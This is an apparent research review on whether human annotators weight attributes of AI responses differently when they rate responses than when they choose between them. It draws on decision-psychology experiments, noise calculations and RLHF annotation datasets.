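The engineer problem can't show that choices favour the attribute that is easiest to defend, because technical knowledge was both more important and easier to defend. Someone could have chosen X to avoid a difficult trade-off without thinking about how to justify it.

Other experiments do show that a good reason can change a choice when no attribute has become more important. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Simonson studied shoppers who are torn between two brands and see a third that is clearly worse than the first but not clearly worse than the second. The first brand becomes more popular, an effect known as the attraction or decoy effect. Being clearly better than the third brand gives shoppers a reason to choose the first. Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they prefer choose the option supported by the best reasons, and found stronger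 effects among people who expected to justify their decisions to others. A pairwise comparison has no third response to act as a decoy, but the effect could occur when users pick the best of four responses, as in Community Alignment.

The evidence that having to justify a choice strengthens prominence itself is much weaker. Selart (1996), in *Structure Compatibility and Restructuring in Judgment and Choice*, tested this with descriptions of medical treatments that differed in effectiveness, the prominent attribute, and pain relief. Some students learned that their answers would stay confidential, and others that a class would discuss them. The students either chose between two treatments or rated both from 0 to 100, and the experiments made the demand for reasons stronger in steps:

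- **80 students** wrote explanations after finishing all their answers. Those who had been promised confidentiality also had to do this, but without advance notice.
- **40 students** took part in a version in which only the accountable ones wrote explanations, and they did so immediately after each choice or pair of ratings.
- **48 students** answered as if they were physicians, with the same rule about explanations.

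Accountability had no reliable effect on prominence in any of the three experiments. Selart thought the pressure might have been too weak, or that the more effective treatment was so easy to justify that nobody needed prompting. Simonson and Nye had earlier found that accountability mattered only when the normatively correct option was easier to justify. This fits the idea that asking people for reasons helps whichever option has the better argument, whether or not that option is better on the prominent attribute.

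The think-aloud records from 1994 also count against justification as the main cause. Montgomery and colleagues looked for arguments that exaggerated the difference on the prominent attribute or played down the other one. In one problem, students picked a book for a train journey, and many who liked the more interesting book said it didn't matter if it was too short, since they could read it slowly or twice. Students who chose gave an average of 5.88 such arguments, and students who rated gave 3.12. Choosing does seem to make people argue more for their favourite, but students who chose gave the prominent attribute about as much weight as students who rated.

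The size of the differences had a more consistent effect than accountability. In Selart's experiments, prominence was weaker when the treatments were close on both attributes (41 against 36 for effectiveness, for example) than when they were far apart (41 against 1). Part of this effect may be reasonable. The treatment that scored 1 for effectiveness scored 78 for pain relief, but many people would reject a treatment that barely works, however comfortable it is. Raters may reject a response with a dangerous error for the same reason. Their choice would then reflect a minimum standard that any format should capture.

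### What annotators would defend

Researchers still have to infer which attribute is prominent in AI responses, and their guesses can be wrong. Accuracy is the natural candidate for a question about Apollo 11, and safety for a question about drug doses. In a 1990 experiment, Montgomery and colleagues assumed that a hungry person choosing a restaurant would care most about portion size. Only 15% of choices followed portion size, because nearly everyone chose the tastier food. The researchers excluded the problem from their main analysis rather than relabel taste as the prominent attribute after seeing the results. For AI responses, researchers could avoid guessing by having annotators rank the attributes for each type of prompt before they judge any responses.

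Annotation guidelines may determine which attribute annotators treat as more important. Participants in the engineer problem were told this directly, much as a guideline might tell annotators. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, the prominent attribute could be instruction following, which probably also fits a numeric scale best. Scale compatibility would then raise its weight in ratings, and prominence would raise its weight in pairwise labels. The two could cancel out, so finding no gap between the formats would not show that both effects are absent. If accuracy is prominent instead, the two effects would favour different attributes, and the gap for the Apollo pair should be larger.

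Researchers could test this by giving two groups guidelines that differ only in which of the two attributes they rank as more important. The groups should weight the attributes somewhat differently in either format, since they are following instructions. If choices give extra weight to the prominent attribute, the difference between groups should be larger in pairwise labels than in ratings.

An annotator may also find a less important attribute easier to defend. Any reviewer can see that Response A has no title, but checking where Buzz Aldrin was takes knowledge or a search. An annotator who cares most about accuracy but isn't sure of the fact might choose B because nobody can dispute the missing title. What counts as a good defence also depends on the person and the situation. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability in management, found that accountable creatives gave research less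 weight than those who were not accountable. To separate importance from defensibility, researchers would need conflict pairs in which annotators say that one attribute matters more but that a choice based on the other is easier to defend.

With pairs like these, they could also test the effect of requiring a written reason. If justification drives the weighting, a required reason should shift pairwise labels towards the defensible attribute more than it shifts ratings. Selart's results suggest that the change would be small or absent. A required reason might also narrow the gap between formats, because annotators can give reasons for ratings too, as they do under the HelpSteer3 guidelines. The effect may also depend on whom the reason is for. In *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, Connolly, Reb and Kausel eliminated the decoy effect in two experiments by making people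 think about whether they might regret their decision. Asking annotators what they might regret could therefore work differently from giving them a comment box that a supervisor will read.

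## Judging one response or two, and other rival explanations

Switching from ratings to pairwise labels changes the kind of answer an annotator gives, and usually also means they see two responses at once. Either change could alter how much each attribute counts. In a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, participants judged ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave them $500 each. When participants saw both and chose the more acceptable one, 75% picked the first. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the second as more acceptable.

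Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, attribute this apparent reversal between choices and ratings to whether people saw the options together (joint evaluation) or apart (separate evaluation). Their evidence is that similar reversals occur even when everyone gives the same kind of answer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one slightly more ($33,200 against $31,200). Among students who saw only one candidate, the more experienced one got much less ($26,800 against $32,700). The small gap in joint evaluation could be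 chance, but the change between the two conditions was far too large for that.

### Four ways to ask

Crossing the kind of answer with the view of the competitor gives four tasks. For the Apollo summaries they would look like this:

| Task | Question to the annotator | Sees the other response? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | How good is this summary, from 1 to 7? | No | Number |
| Joint rating | How good is each of these two summaries, from 1 to 7? | Yes | Number |
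| Joint choice | Which of these two summaries is better? | Yes | Pick one |
| Separate accept-or-reject | Is this summary good enough, yes or no? | No | Yes or no |

Studies usually compare separate ratings with joint choices, which differ both in whether people see one response or two at a time and in whether they rate or choose. Comparing separate ratings with joint ratings changes only how many responses people see, and comparing joint ratings with joint choices changes only whether they rate or choose. The 1990 experiment by Montgomery and colleagues includes all three conditions. Taken at face value, 7 of the 17 points between separate ratings and choices come from seeing the options together and 10 from choosing instead of rating, although ties make both figures less certain.

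When annotators see only one response at a time, accepting or rejecting it is the closest they can come to making a choice. But the verdict depends on how strict the annotator is, and if they accept both responses, researchers can't tell which one they prefer. Researchers would have to compare the share of annotators who accept each response.

Separate evaluation is also a matter of degree. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who judge options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare. An annotator who rates five responses to the same prompt in a row is partly doing joint evaluation by the end. Evaluation is fully separate only if the annotator never sees the other responses.

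### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee explains these reversals by arguing that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a good grade average was, but not whether 10 or 70 programs in an unfamiliar language was a lot. On a scale from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea), they rated how well they could judge the grade average at 3.7 and the number of programs at 2.1. Comparing two candidates solves the problem, because anyone can see that 70 is much more than 10. An attribute that is hard to judge alone therefore gains weight in joint evaluation.

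A value is easy to judge when people know where it stands among other possible values. Hsee and colleagues showed this by having 294 students rate an applicant from 0 to 10 based on an invented exam score. Each student saw one score. Students who had no information about the exam gave an applicant with 1,100 points an average rating of 5.13 and one with 1,400 points an average of 5.84. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.04 and 8.30.

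The same kind of information can remove a reversal. Another experiment by Hsee, with 202 students, used two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had .003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had .01%. In separate evaluation, students would pay $212 for the clearer one and $256 for the larger one. In joint evaluation, they would pay more for the clearer one, $228 compared with $204. Other students were told that distortion ranges from .002% to .012% across the market. They would pay more for the clearer one in both conditions, by $222 to $177 separately and $222 to $186 jointly. The price scale and the importance of sound quality were the same throughout, so neither scale compatibility nor prominence explains the change. The circularity objection also applies less to evaluability than to compatibility, because people can report how well they can judge an attribute.

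Errors and omissions are likely to be hard to judge when an annotator sees only one AI response. An annotator who doesn't remember which astronaut stayed in lunar orbit has no reason to doubt Response B when it appears alone. If Response A appears beside it and names Michael Collins, the annotator can see that one of them must be wrong and look up the answer. Similarly, an annotator may not notice that an answer about a medicine leaves out a side effect until another answer mentions it. Instruction following is much easier to judge from a single response because the prompt lists the instructions. If there are five, the annotator can see that following all five is the maximum.

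Evaluability predicts that annotators will rate B higher and choose A, as scale compatibility and prominence together do. Instruction following has a known minimum and maximum, which was supposed to make it fit a rating scale but also makes it easy to judge in a single response. So the result that the response-format hypothesis predicts for the Apollo pair could appear even if the kind of answer had no effect on the weights.

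The explanations differ in what should close the gap. If evaluability is responsible, annotators who know the history of Apollo 11, or who get a fact-check with each response, should give accuracy similar weight in separate ratings and in choices. If scale compatibility is responsible, a fact-check would not reduce the gap unless it changed how easily annotators could convert accuracy into points.

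Evaluability could also produce disagreements outside conflict pairs. In one of Hsee's experiments, people valued a 24-piece dinnerware set with nothing broken and a 40-piece set with nine broken pieces, which contained everything in the smaller set plus seven more intact pieces. People who saw both sets would pay more for the larger one, but among people who saw only one set, those shown the smaller would pay more. Similarly, a response that contains all of its competitor's advice, three more good suggestions and a clumsy one might get a lower rating when judged separately but win a direct comparison. An analyst who looked only for trade-offs between accuracy and instruction following would miss this kind of disagreement.

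Bazerman and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the neighbour experiment: people attend to what they think they should consider when they see options side by side, but follow what they want when they see one alone. If so, pairwise labels might favour the most defensible attribute because both responses are in view, and joint ratings would favour it just as much. Hsee and colleagues find the idea plausible for money and fairness, but object that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute people want and which they think they should consider, as when an employer weighs grades against experience. The idea also doesn't explain why information about the range of distortion removed the reversal for CD changers.

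### Price, brand and the opposite prediction

Research on shopping gives a reason to expect countable attributes to matter more in choices than in ratings. In *Attribute-task compatibility as a determinant of consumer preference reversals*, Nowlis and Simonson (1997) distinguish "comparable" attributes such as price, which people can compare precisely and easily, from "enriched" attributes such as brand name, which are harder to compare but mean more on their own. In a series of studies, comparable attributes had more weight relative to enriched ones when people compared products directly than when they evaluated each product individually.

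In one experiment with microwave ovens, people who had to choose tended to favour cheaper, lower-quality products, such as a Goldstar at $139. People who rated how likely they were to buy each product favoured better, more expensive ones, such as a Panasonic at $179. Someone choosing between these two can ask whether the Panasonic name is worth another $40, while someone rating the Panasonic may just see a good brand at a reasonable price.

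Evaluability doesn't readily explain this reversal, because the people who gave ratings also saw all the products at once, as Hsee and colleagues note. Telling people that microwaves cost from $99 to $299 did not reduce the reversal either. Hsee and colleagues reply that most people already know what a microwave costs, and that such a wide range may even make a $40 difference look smaller. They accept that changing the kind of answer people gave was enough to produce a reversal. People who rate products one by one seem able to treat each as a separate case even when they can see the others.

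A strict version of scale compatibility is consistent with this result. Purchase likelihood isn't measured in dollars, so the ratings shared no unit with price that would have raised its weight. The looser version, in which anything countable converts easily into a rating, fits less well, because price is fully countable and yet mattered less in ratings than in choices. The result may also be a problem for prominence, because if shoppers care more about quality than price, choices should have favoured the Panasonic.

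If one AI response follows five instructions and another follows three, the difference is precise, so instruction following might count for more in pairwise labels. A fluent, authoritative style might work like a brand name and count for more in separate ratings. It is unclear whether accuracy is more like price or brand. Annotators who count errors treat it like price, while those who form an impression of a response's trustworthiness treat it more like brand. In the second case, annotators could choose B in a pairwise comparison but rate A higher when judging each response separately, which is the reverse of the original prediction.

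| Explanation | When the number of instructions followed should count for more | What joint ratings should resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Scale compatibility | When the answer is a number | Separate ratings |
| Evaluability | When the annotator sees one response | Joint choices |
| Comparable and enriched attributes | When the annotator chooses | Separate ratings, if the microwave result carries over |

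These predictions are inferences from experiments on job candidates and consumer goods, but they at least show that a difference in either direction would fit some published theory.

### Rating two responses side by side

Bansal and colleagues collected joint ratings, in which annotators saw two AI responses together and scored each from 1 to 7. They converted each pair of scores into a preference or a tie, and did the same with ratings they had collected one response at a time. The two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers suggest that annotators focus on different attributes when they see a pair than when they see one response.

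That may be true, but the check doesn't show it. The disagreement rate was about the same as the one between separate ratings and pairwise labels in the same project, but the two rates could be equal even if the disagreements involved different pairs and had different causes. The similar rates therefore don't show that the view matters and the kind of answer doesn't. To find out whether the kind of answer matters, the researchers would have had to compare joint ratings with joint choices, and they didn't report that comparison.

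There was also no repeat baseline, meaning a second round of separate ratings to compare with the first. Without it, nobody can say how much of the 58% comes from seeing both responses. A rough calculation suggests that the baseline could be high. The separate ratings tied for 40.8% of pairs and favoured one response or the other for 29.1% and 30.0%. Suppose the joint ratings had the same proportions but were otherwise completely unrelated to the separate ones. The two would then agree by chance in

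0.408² + 0.291² + 0.300² = 0.34

of pairs, and disagree in 66%. The observed 58% is only 8 points better than that. Part of the reason is that a tie in one set and a winner in the other counts as a disagreement, even though a single point on the scale can separate the two. With labels this loosely related, a second round of separate ratings might well have disagreed with the first almost as often.

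### How much disagreement noise can produce

People don't give the same answer every time, and this alone can make ratings and choices contradict each other. Suppose one response is truly better than another by 0.5 points on a 7-point scale. In either format, the annotator's impression of each response has a random error drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the annotator rates or chooses according to these impressions. The attribute weights are identical in both formats, and there are no ties.

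The difference between the two impressions has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The annotator favours the worse response whenever that difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

p = Φ(−0.5 / 1.41) = 0.36

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the errors in the two formats are independent, the formats contradict each other when exactly one of them is wrong:

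P(contradiction) = 2 × p × (1 − p) = 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.46

So 46% of such pairs would produce a contradiction with no change in what the annotator values. The rate falls quickly as the responses move apart:

| True gap | Each format favours the worse response | The formats contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36% | 46% |
| 1 point | 24% | 36% |
| 2 points | 8% | 14% |
| 3 points | 2% | 3% |

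A standard deviation of 1 is plausible. In Bansal and colleagues' data, one annotator's rating differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. If errors are normally distributed, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 for an individual rating, although some of that reflects real differences in taste. Averaging three annotators in each format would lower the contradiction rate, but only to 39% for a true gap of 0.5 points.

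A surplus of pairs in which annotators choose the more accurate response but rate the other one higher could come from a change in weights or from noisier ratings. If both formats are equally noisy, the contradictions should be balanced. In the example, the rating is right and the choice wrong in 23% of pairs, and the reverse happens in another 23%. If the errors in ratings are twice as large, annotators still choose the better response 64% of the time but rate it higher only 57% of the time. Choices will then appear to favour accuracy more than ratings do if the better response is usually the more accurate one.

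Adding symmetric noise pushes one person's answers towards an even split but not past it, so it can't fully explain why an annotator would usually choose A but usually rate B higher. In a group, noise alone can reverse the majority, because some people's preferences are stronger than others'. This could happen if 60 of 100 annotators slightly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. When choosing, the first group picks A 90% of the time and the second always picks B, so A gets 54 votes. If errors are three times as large in ratings, the first group rates A higher only about 67% of the time, while the second still nearly always rates B higher. Only about 40 of the 100 then favour A, although nobody's preferences have changed.

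In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which combinations of results are possible when preferences are stable but people differ and make errors. They applied this to experiments in which people either chose between two lotteries or stated the amount or probability that would make two options equally good. In 70–80% of the experiments, the safer lottery did better in choices than in these valuations, as in classic preference reversals. Yet group totals from 80–90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

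The result changed when they linked each person's choices to their valuations. Assuming normally distributed preferences and errors, they rejected the hypothesis of stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices were more cautious than valuations in roughly half the groups and less cautious in the other half. So noise doesn't explain all the differences, but the remaining ones don't follow the direction the older literature suggests.

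For AI data, this is a good reason to have the same annotators use both formats, preferably more than once each. But an annotator who has compared two responses can no longer rate either one independently of the other. Collecting the separate ratings first and the comparisons some days later would reduce this problem.

### When hard comparisons bias the answers

Noise also varies between pairs. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that comparisons are hard when each option has large advantages over the other. In their data, people contradicted themselves on repeated problems 15 percentage points more often when trade-offs were most complex than when they were least complex. The conflict pairs that reveal attribute weights are therefore likely to be among the noisiest.

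In their model, difficulty in comparing options makes choices between two of them erratic but not biased, whereas it does bias valuations. Someone who goes down a list of prices and can't easily compare a lottery with them will tend to settle near the middle of the list. Lotteries that are hard to compare with money therefore get prices too close to the middle, which can reverse the lotteries' order even though the person has one set of preferences. The model implies that reversals should disappear if people value the lotteries in a different unit, and they did when people gave probabilities instead of amounts of money. This result doesn't rule out scale compatibility, which also predicts a change because a probability matches a different attribute of the lottery.

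Something similar could happen on a 1-to-7 scale, although Shubatt and Yang did not test quality ratings. An annotator who struggles to assess a technical answer that deserves a 6 may give it a safe 4, but give a simple answer the 5 it deserves. Seeing both together, the same annotator might notice that the technical answer covers more and choose it. An analyst could conclude that ratings give completeness less weight, when the difference was in how hard the responses were to assess.

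### Adding or multiplying

People may also keep the same weights but combine the attributes differently. In *A Change-of-Process Theory for Contextual Effects and Preference Reversals*, Mellers, Ordóñez and Birnbaum (1992) proposed that people add their impressions of a bet's chance of winning and the value of its prize when rating how attractive it is, but multiply those same impressions when naming a price.

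The test of the theory used 36 bets that combined six chances of winning with six prizes. Some students rated the bets from 0 to 80, and others stated the most they would pay for each. If people add the chance and the prize, a larger prize should raise the rating by the same amount whether the chance of winning is high or low. If they multiply them, a larger prize should matter more when the chance is high. The ratings came close to the additive pattern, and the theory accounted for the prices with a multiplicative rule and the same underlying values.

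The Apollo pair shows how this could pass for a change in weights. With a weight of 0.2 on accuracy, the linear score gives A 0.68 and B 0.8. A multiplicative score with the same weights raises each attribute to the power of its weight:

score(A) = 1^0.2 × 0.6^0.8 = 0.66

score(B) = 0^0.2 × 1^0.8 = 0

An annotator who adds prefers B, and one who multiplies prefers A, because a score of zero for accuracy makes the whole product zero. If annotators added when rating and multiplied when choosing, an analyst who fitted the linear score to both would conclude that accuracy carried more weight in choices. Mellers and colleagues compared ratings with prices, not with choices, so there is no direct evidence that annotators do this. Researchers could test it by using responses with several levels of accuracy and instruction following and checking whether good formatting adds less to a response full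 of errors.

The rule people use may depend on the other items in the batch. In these experiments, changing whether most of the bets were good or poor affected the spacing of the ratings but hardly their order. Including bets with zero or negative outcomes did change the order, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to more people using a multiplying rule. A batch that contains useless or dangerous responses might likewise change how annotators rate the others. If a study used different batches for ratings and pairwise labels, an effect of the batch could then look like an effect of the format.

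## What people do when they label the same responses both ways

Experiments with job candidates, bets and consumer goods can't show how often ratings and choices conflict for AI responses. A few researchers have collected both for the same responses and found plenty of conflict, but most recorded only an overall judgement, so it is hard to tell whether attribute weights differed between the two formats.

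### Two groups of workers and 500 pairs

Bansal and colleagues took 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge them. Thirteen workers rated the responses one at a time, and thirteen others compared them in pairs. Four workers judged each item. To compare the formats, the researchers used three of the four, averaging and rounding their ratings and taking the majority of their choices. They then converted the ratings into preferences. The results, as percentages of all pairs, were:

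| Ratings favoured | Choosers said "equal" | Choosers preferred Response 1 | Choosers preferred Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (a tie) | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Response 1 | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Response 2 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

The formats gave the same result for 13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2 = 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed about 59.4%. (The text of the paper gives 58% for people, but according to the tables that figure belongs to the AI labels.)

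In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. This happened in 45.0% of pairs (12.4 + 15.1 + 8.2 + 9.3), while the formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% (7.8 + 6.4). Both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about 34% of those (14.2 / 41.5).

The two procedures produce ties in different ways. Choosers saw a tie option labelled "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)". Raters saw one response at a time and couldn't know when their scores would produce a tie. Rounding the average scores created more ties. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 for one response and 4, 4 and 3 for the other both round to 4, although the averages are two thirds of a point apart. A change in attribute weights could also turn a tie into a winner, but the 45% can't be taken as evidence that the weights changed.

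People disagree about ties even when they use the same format. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared the same 120 pairs. When two of them gave different verdicts, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner 63% of the time.

### Is a third a lot?

If the two groups' winners had been unrelated, they would have contradicted each other about half the time, so 34% is well below chance. Noise alone could produce that rate. In the earlier noise example, with three annotators averaged in each format, a true gap of about 0.6 points gives 34% contradictions even if both formats weight attributes the same way.

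Contradictions were more common in close pairs, as we would expect if they came from noise. The two responses' ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats picked the same winner, and by 1.28 points when they picked opposite winners. But a change in how people weight attributes would also cause contradictions mainly in close pairs, where a small shift is enough to change the winner.

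Bansal and colleagues also measured agreement within the pairwise format. They compared a fourth annotator's choices with the majority of the other three and got 62.7%. This looks much better than 40.6%, but they gave half credit whenever one side said "equal" and the other picked a winner. Under the same rule, agreement between ratings and choices is

40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%

The raters agreed with the choosers about as well as one chooser agreed with three others. But the scoring rule is generous enough that two unrelated sets of labels with these shares of ties and winners would score about 56%.

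The format may still have had an effect. A panel of three should be less noisy than one person, so two panels using the same format should agree with each other more than one person agrees with a panel. The rating and choice panels agreed hardly any more than that. Ratings may be noisier than choices, the format may have changed the weights, or the two groups of workers may have had different tastes. When the researchers redrew which three of the four annotators counted, the disagreement rate had a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points. But every draw came from the same two groups of thirteen, so this check can't rule out a difference between the groups.

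### What the annotators wrote

Bansal and colleagues' abstract describes a case where people rated a denser response higher but preferred accuracy when comparing. If this were typical, it would fit the prediction that choices give more weight to a defensible attribute like accuracy. But in the paper's first worked example, the choosers liked the denser response and the raters penalised it.

The examples come from a separate exercise with 50 instructions and 100 responses. Three people judged each item and wrote a line or two explaining why. Again, different people did the rating and the choosing. The paper prints six examples, and in three of them the two groups preferred opposite responses.

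The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that included the word "peeling" and named PersonX and PersonY once each. Both responses broke several of these rules, but Response 2, a short story about sharing an orange, broke them more flagrantly. Raters gave Response 1 scores of 4, 4 and 5, and Response 2 scores of 2, 1 and 2. The rater who gave the 1 justified it by listing three faults. But two of the three people who chose between the responses preferred Response 2, and one of them called Response 1 "kind of boring in comparison".

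In the counter-attack example, the task was to write a question about how often an event happens without mentioning the answer. Two of the three people who compared the responses preferred Response 1, one of them because Response 2 gave the answer away. The raters scored Response 2 slightly higher (an average of 6.7 against 6), and one wrote that it met the requirements.

Both responses described the Age of Empires video game series using a supplied text, and both stopped mid-sentence. All three people who chose between them preferred Response 2 because it had more information. It had more because it copied the supplied text, and one rater gave it a 2 for copying. But the ratings favoured Response 1, by 5 to 4.

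The orange example fits scale compatibility fairly well, since at least one rater did count broken instructions. It doesn't fit the idea that choosers favour what is easiest to defend, because "less boring" is a weaker defence than "follows more of the rules". In the counter-attack example, the instruction mattered more to the choosers than to the raters. Factual accuracy played no part in any of these three examples. It did decide both the ratings and the choices in another printed example, about Manchester United's record goalscorer. Raters gave the correct answer a 7 and the invented one a 1, and every chooser picked the correct one. The wrong answer had nothing else in its favour, so we can't use this pair to tell how either format weights accuracy against other attributes.

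Three contradictions can show that a pattern is possible and help researchers decide what to test. They can't show how common the pattern is, especially when researchers have picked them from a larger set. They also can't show whether the raters would have chosen differently from the choosers, since no one did both tasks.

The researchers measured only two attributes across the larger dataset, length and the number of different words. Neither mattered much in either format. Preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words in the human comparisons, and the average length at each rating from 2 to 7 stayed between 45 and 50 words with no clear trend. If "denser" means longer or more varied, these figures don't support the idea that raters reward it. But the responses were all fairly short, so length had little chance to affect the labels.

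### How far to trust an explanation

Even many explanations would be an uncertain guide to attribute weights, because people can give reasons for choices they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then explain each choice. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that people associated the planet Venus with Lucifer. When shown the rejected answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, this person praised its "specific and accurate information".

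The page showed only one response, so some participants may have forgotten which one they had picked. Bansal and colleagues' workers wrote their reasons on the same form as their judgements, with the text still in view, so they are less likely to have mixed up the responses. But the result does show that a reason can be fluent and specific without having led to the choice.

Wang and colleagues collected far more explanations for HelpSteer2-Preference, where annotators had to justify each graded comparison. Of the 6,618 explanations that a language model sorted by topic, 61% discussed correctness, 24% discussed length, and only 6% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or an authoritative tone. Earlier research had found that style influences judgements substantially. Wang and colleagues take the low figure as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance, but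 annotators may also have left style out because it sounds like a poor reason. The ratings have no matching explanations, so the counts can't show whether annotators' reasons differ by format.

### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, removed the difference between groups by having the same 33 students from a graduate computer science course use both formats. The 720 pairs came from a dataset published by Anthropic, half from conversations about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each student rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time and in a different order, compared them in pairs, with the option to say that neither was better. Two students judged each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

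The table compares how well two people agreed within a format with how well one person agreed with themselves across formats. Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Comparison | Same answer | Opposite winners | Kappa | Kappa without ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both rating | 54% | 14% | .38 | .61 |
| Two people, both choosing | 59% | 19% | .40 | .64 |
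| One person, rating and choosing | 60% | 12% | .50 | .56 |

On the full data, changing the format caused no more disagreement than changing the person. Dsouza and Kovatchev still say agreement was weaker across formats than within them, and suggest that the two tasks measure different things. That pattern appears only in the last column, after they removed items on which two annotators' labels were at least three points apart. Removing those items necessarily raises agreement between people but doesn't directly raise one person's consistency, so the reversal is weak evidence that format has an effect.

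Outright contradictions were less common than in the Mechanical Turk data. Students said that neither response was better in 20% of their comparisons, so between 52% and 72% of pairs had a winner in both formats. The winners were opposite in 12% of all pairs, or 17–23% of those with a winner in both formats, compared with 34% for Bansal and colleagues. The responses, scales and annotators all differed, but a lower rate would be expected if some of the earlier contradictions came from using different people.

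The format also affected which items were ambiguous. Two students' ratings were at least three points apart about 10% of the time, and their graded preferences 13% of the time. The overlap between these two sets of items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a little over 0.1 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the task than on the item. But two labels are weak evidence that an item is ambiguous, since one careless answer can produce a gap that large. If the students had rated everything again, they might have disagreed on a different set of items.

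The study didn't estimate attribute weights, and couldn't have from overall judgements alone. Its pairs look promising for estimating them, because in conversations about harmlessness one response may be safer and the other more useful, so the dataset probably contains many conflict pairs. The labels are public, and other researchers could add scores for safety, accuracy and instruction following.

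### How well people agree with themselves

Neither study had anyone repeat the same task, so it is unclear whether 60% agreement across formats is low.

Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated some of their pairwise comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 cases (68%), though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. Agreement was 74% where they had first said "much better" and 59% where they had said "slightly better", but with so few cases the difference could be chance.

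The difference between 68% and 60% can't be attributed to format alone. All 75 comparisons behind the 68% had a winner the first time, whereas Dsouza and Kovatchev's figure includes ties. The participants in those 75 comparisons were also judging answers to their own questions, and the answers differed in whether the model had used personal information about them. Still, the 68% shows that people often fail to repeat a choice even when nothing about the question has changed.

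Ratings also change when people repeat them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines 683 cases in PRISM in which the same annotator scored near-identical material more than once. In 20% of cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, or roughly one step on a 1-to-7 scale. Most differed by less, but one step is enough to change the winner of a close pair. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. This example comes from 44 exact repeats that the researchers selected because the scores had changed by at least 15 points, so it is weak evidence of how common such swings are.

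Agreement between people is a poor substitute for testing the same person twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed only modestly with each other about overall similarity. But when they saw some pairs again in reverse order, every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Similarity isn't preference, but the result shows that people can be much more consistent with themselves than with others. If this were also true of the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the baseline should be well above 54–59%, and 60% agreement across formats would start to look like a real effect of format.

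Pairwise choices can be circular, as when someone chooses A over B, B over C, and then C over A. No three ratings can agree with all of those choices, so at least one choice must conflict with the person's ratings. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that 20 graduate-level annotators often made circular choices or contradicted themselves, especially on harder questions. Circular choices can come from noise, or from people using a different attribute to decide each pair.

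If one format is noisier than the other, the difference in noise can look like a change in weights. Evidence on whether the formats differ in noise is mixed. For the aesthetic judgements in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's was .78 to .92 with pairwise labels and .71 to .87 with ratings. Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no difference in agreement between the two formats. Whether one format is noisier may depend on the material. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts comparing research reports agreed 71% of the time, but their agreement corrected for chance was .50 for law and regulation and .35 for the arts.

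### Looking for labels with attribute scores

To test whether the format changes attribute weights, researchers need ratings and choices for the same responses, along with a score for each attribute. No dataset from 2025 or 2026 seems to have all of this in a form that separates the effect of format from other explanations. Several come close:

| Source | Overall ratings | Choices | Attribute scores | Main obstacle |
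|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | One at a time | Yes | No | Nothing to estimate weights from |
| Infinity-Chat | Yes | Yes | No | Few questions with a correct answer |
| Creative-writing study | No | Yes, 30 pairs | Five, for 50 other pairs | The formats cover different studies |
| Wang and colleagues | Both responses in view | Yes, graded | Five | Guidelines prescribe the trade-offs |

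*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduced Infinity-Chat, a dataset with 31,250 human labels across ratings and pairwise choices. With 25 people judging each item, it would be possible to separate noise from real differences in taste. But the questions are open-ended requests such as "write a metaphor about time", so the dataset is better suited to studying style than accuracy.

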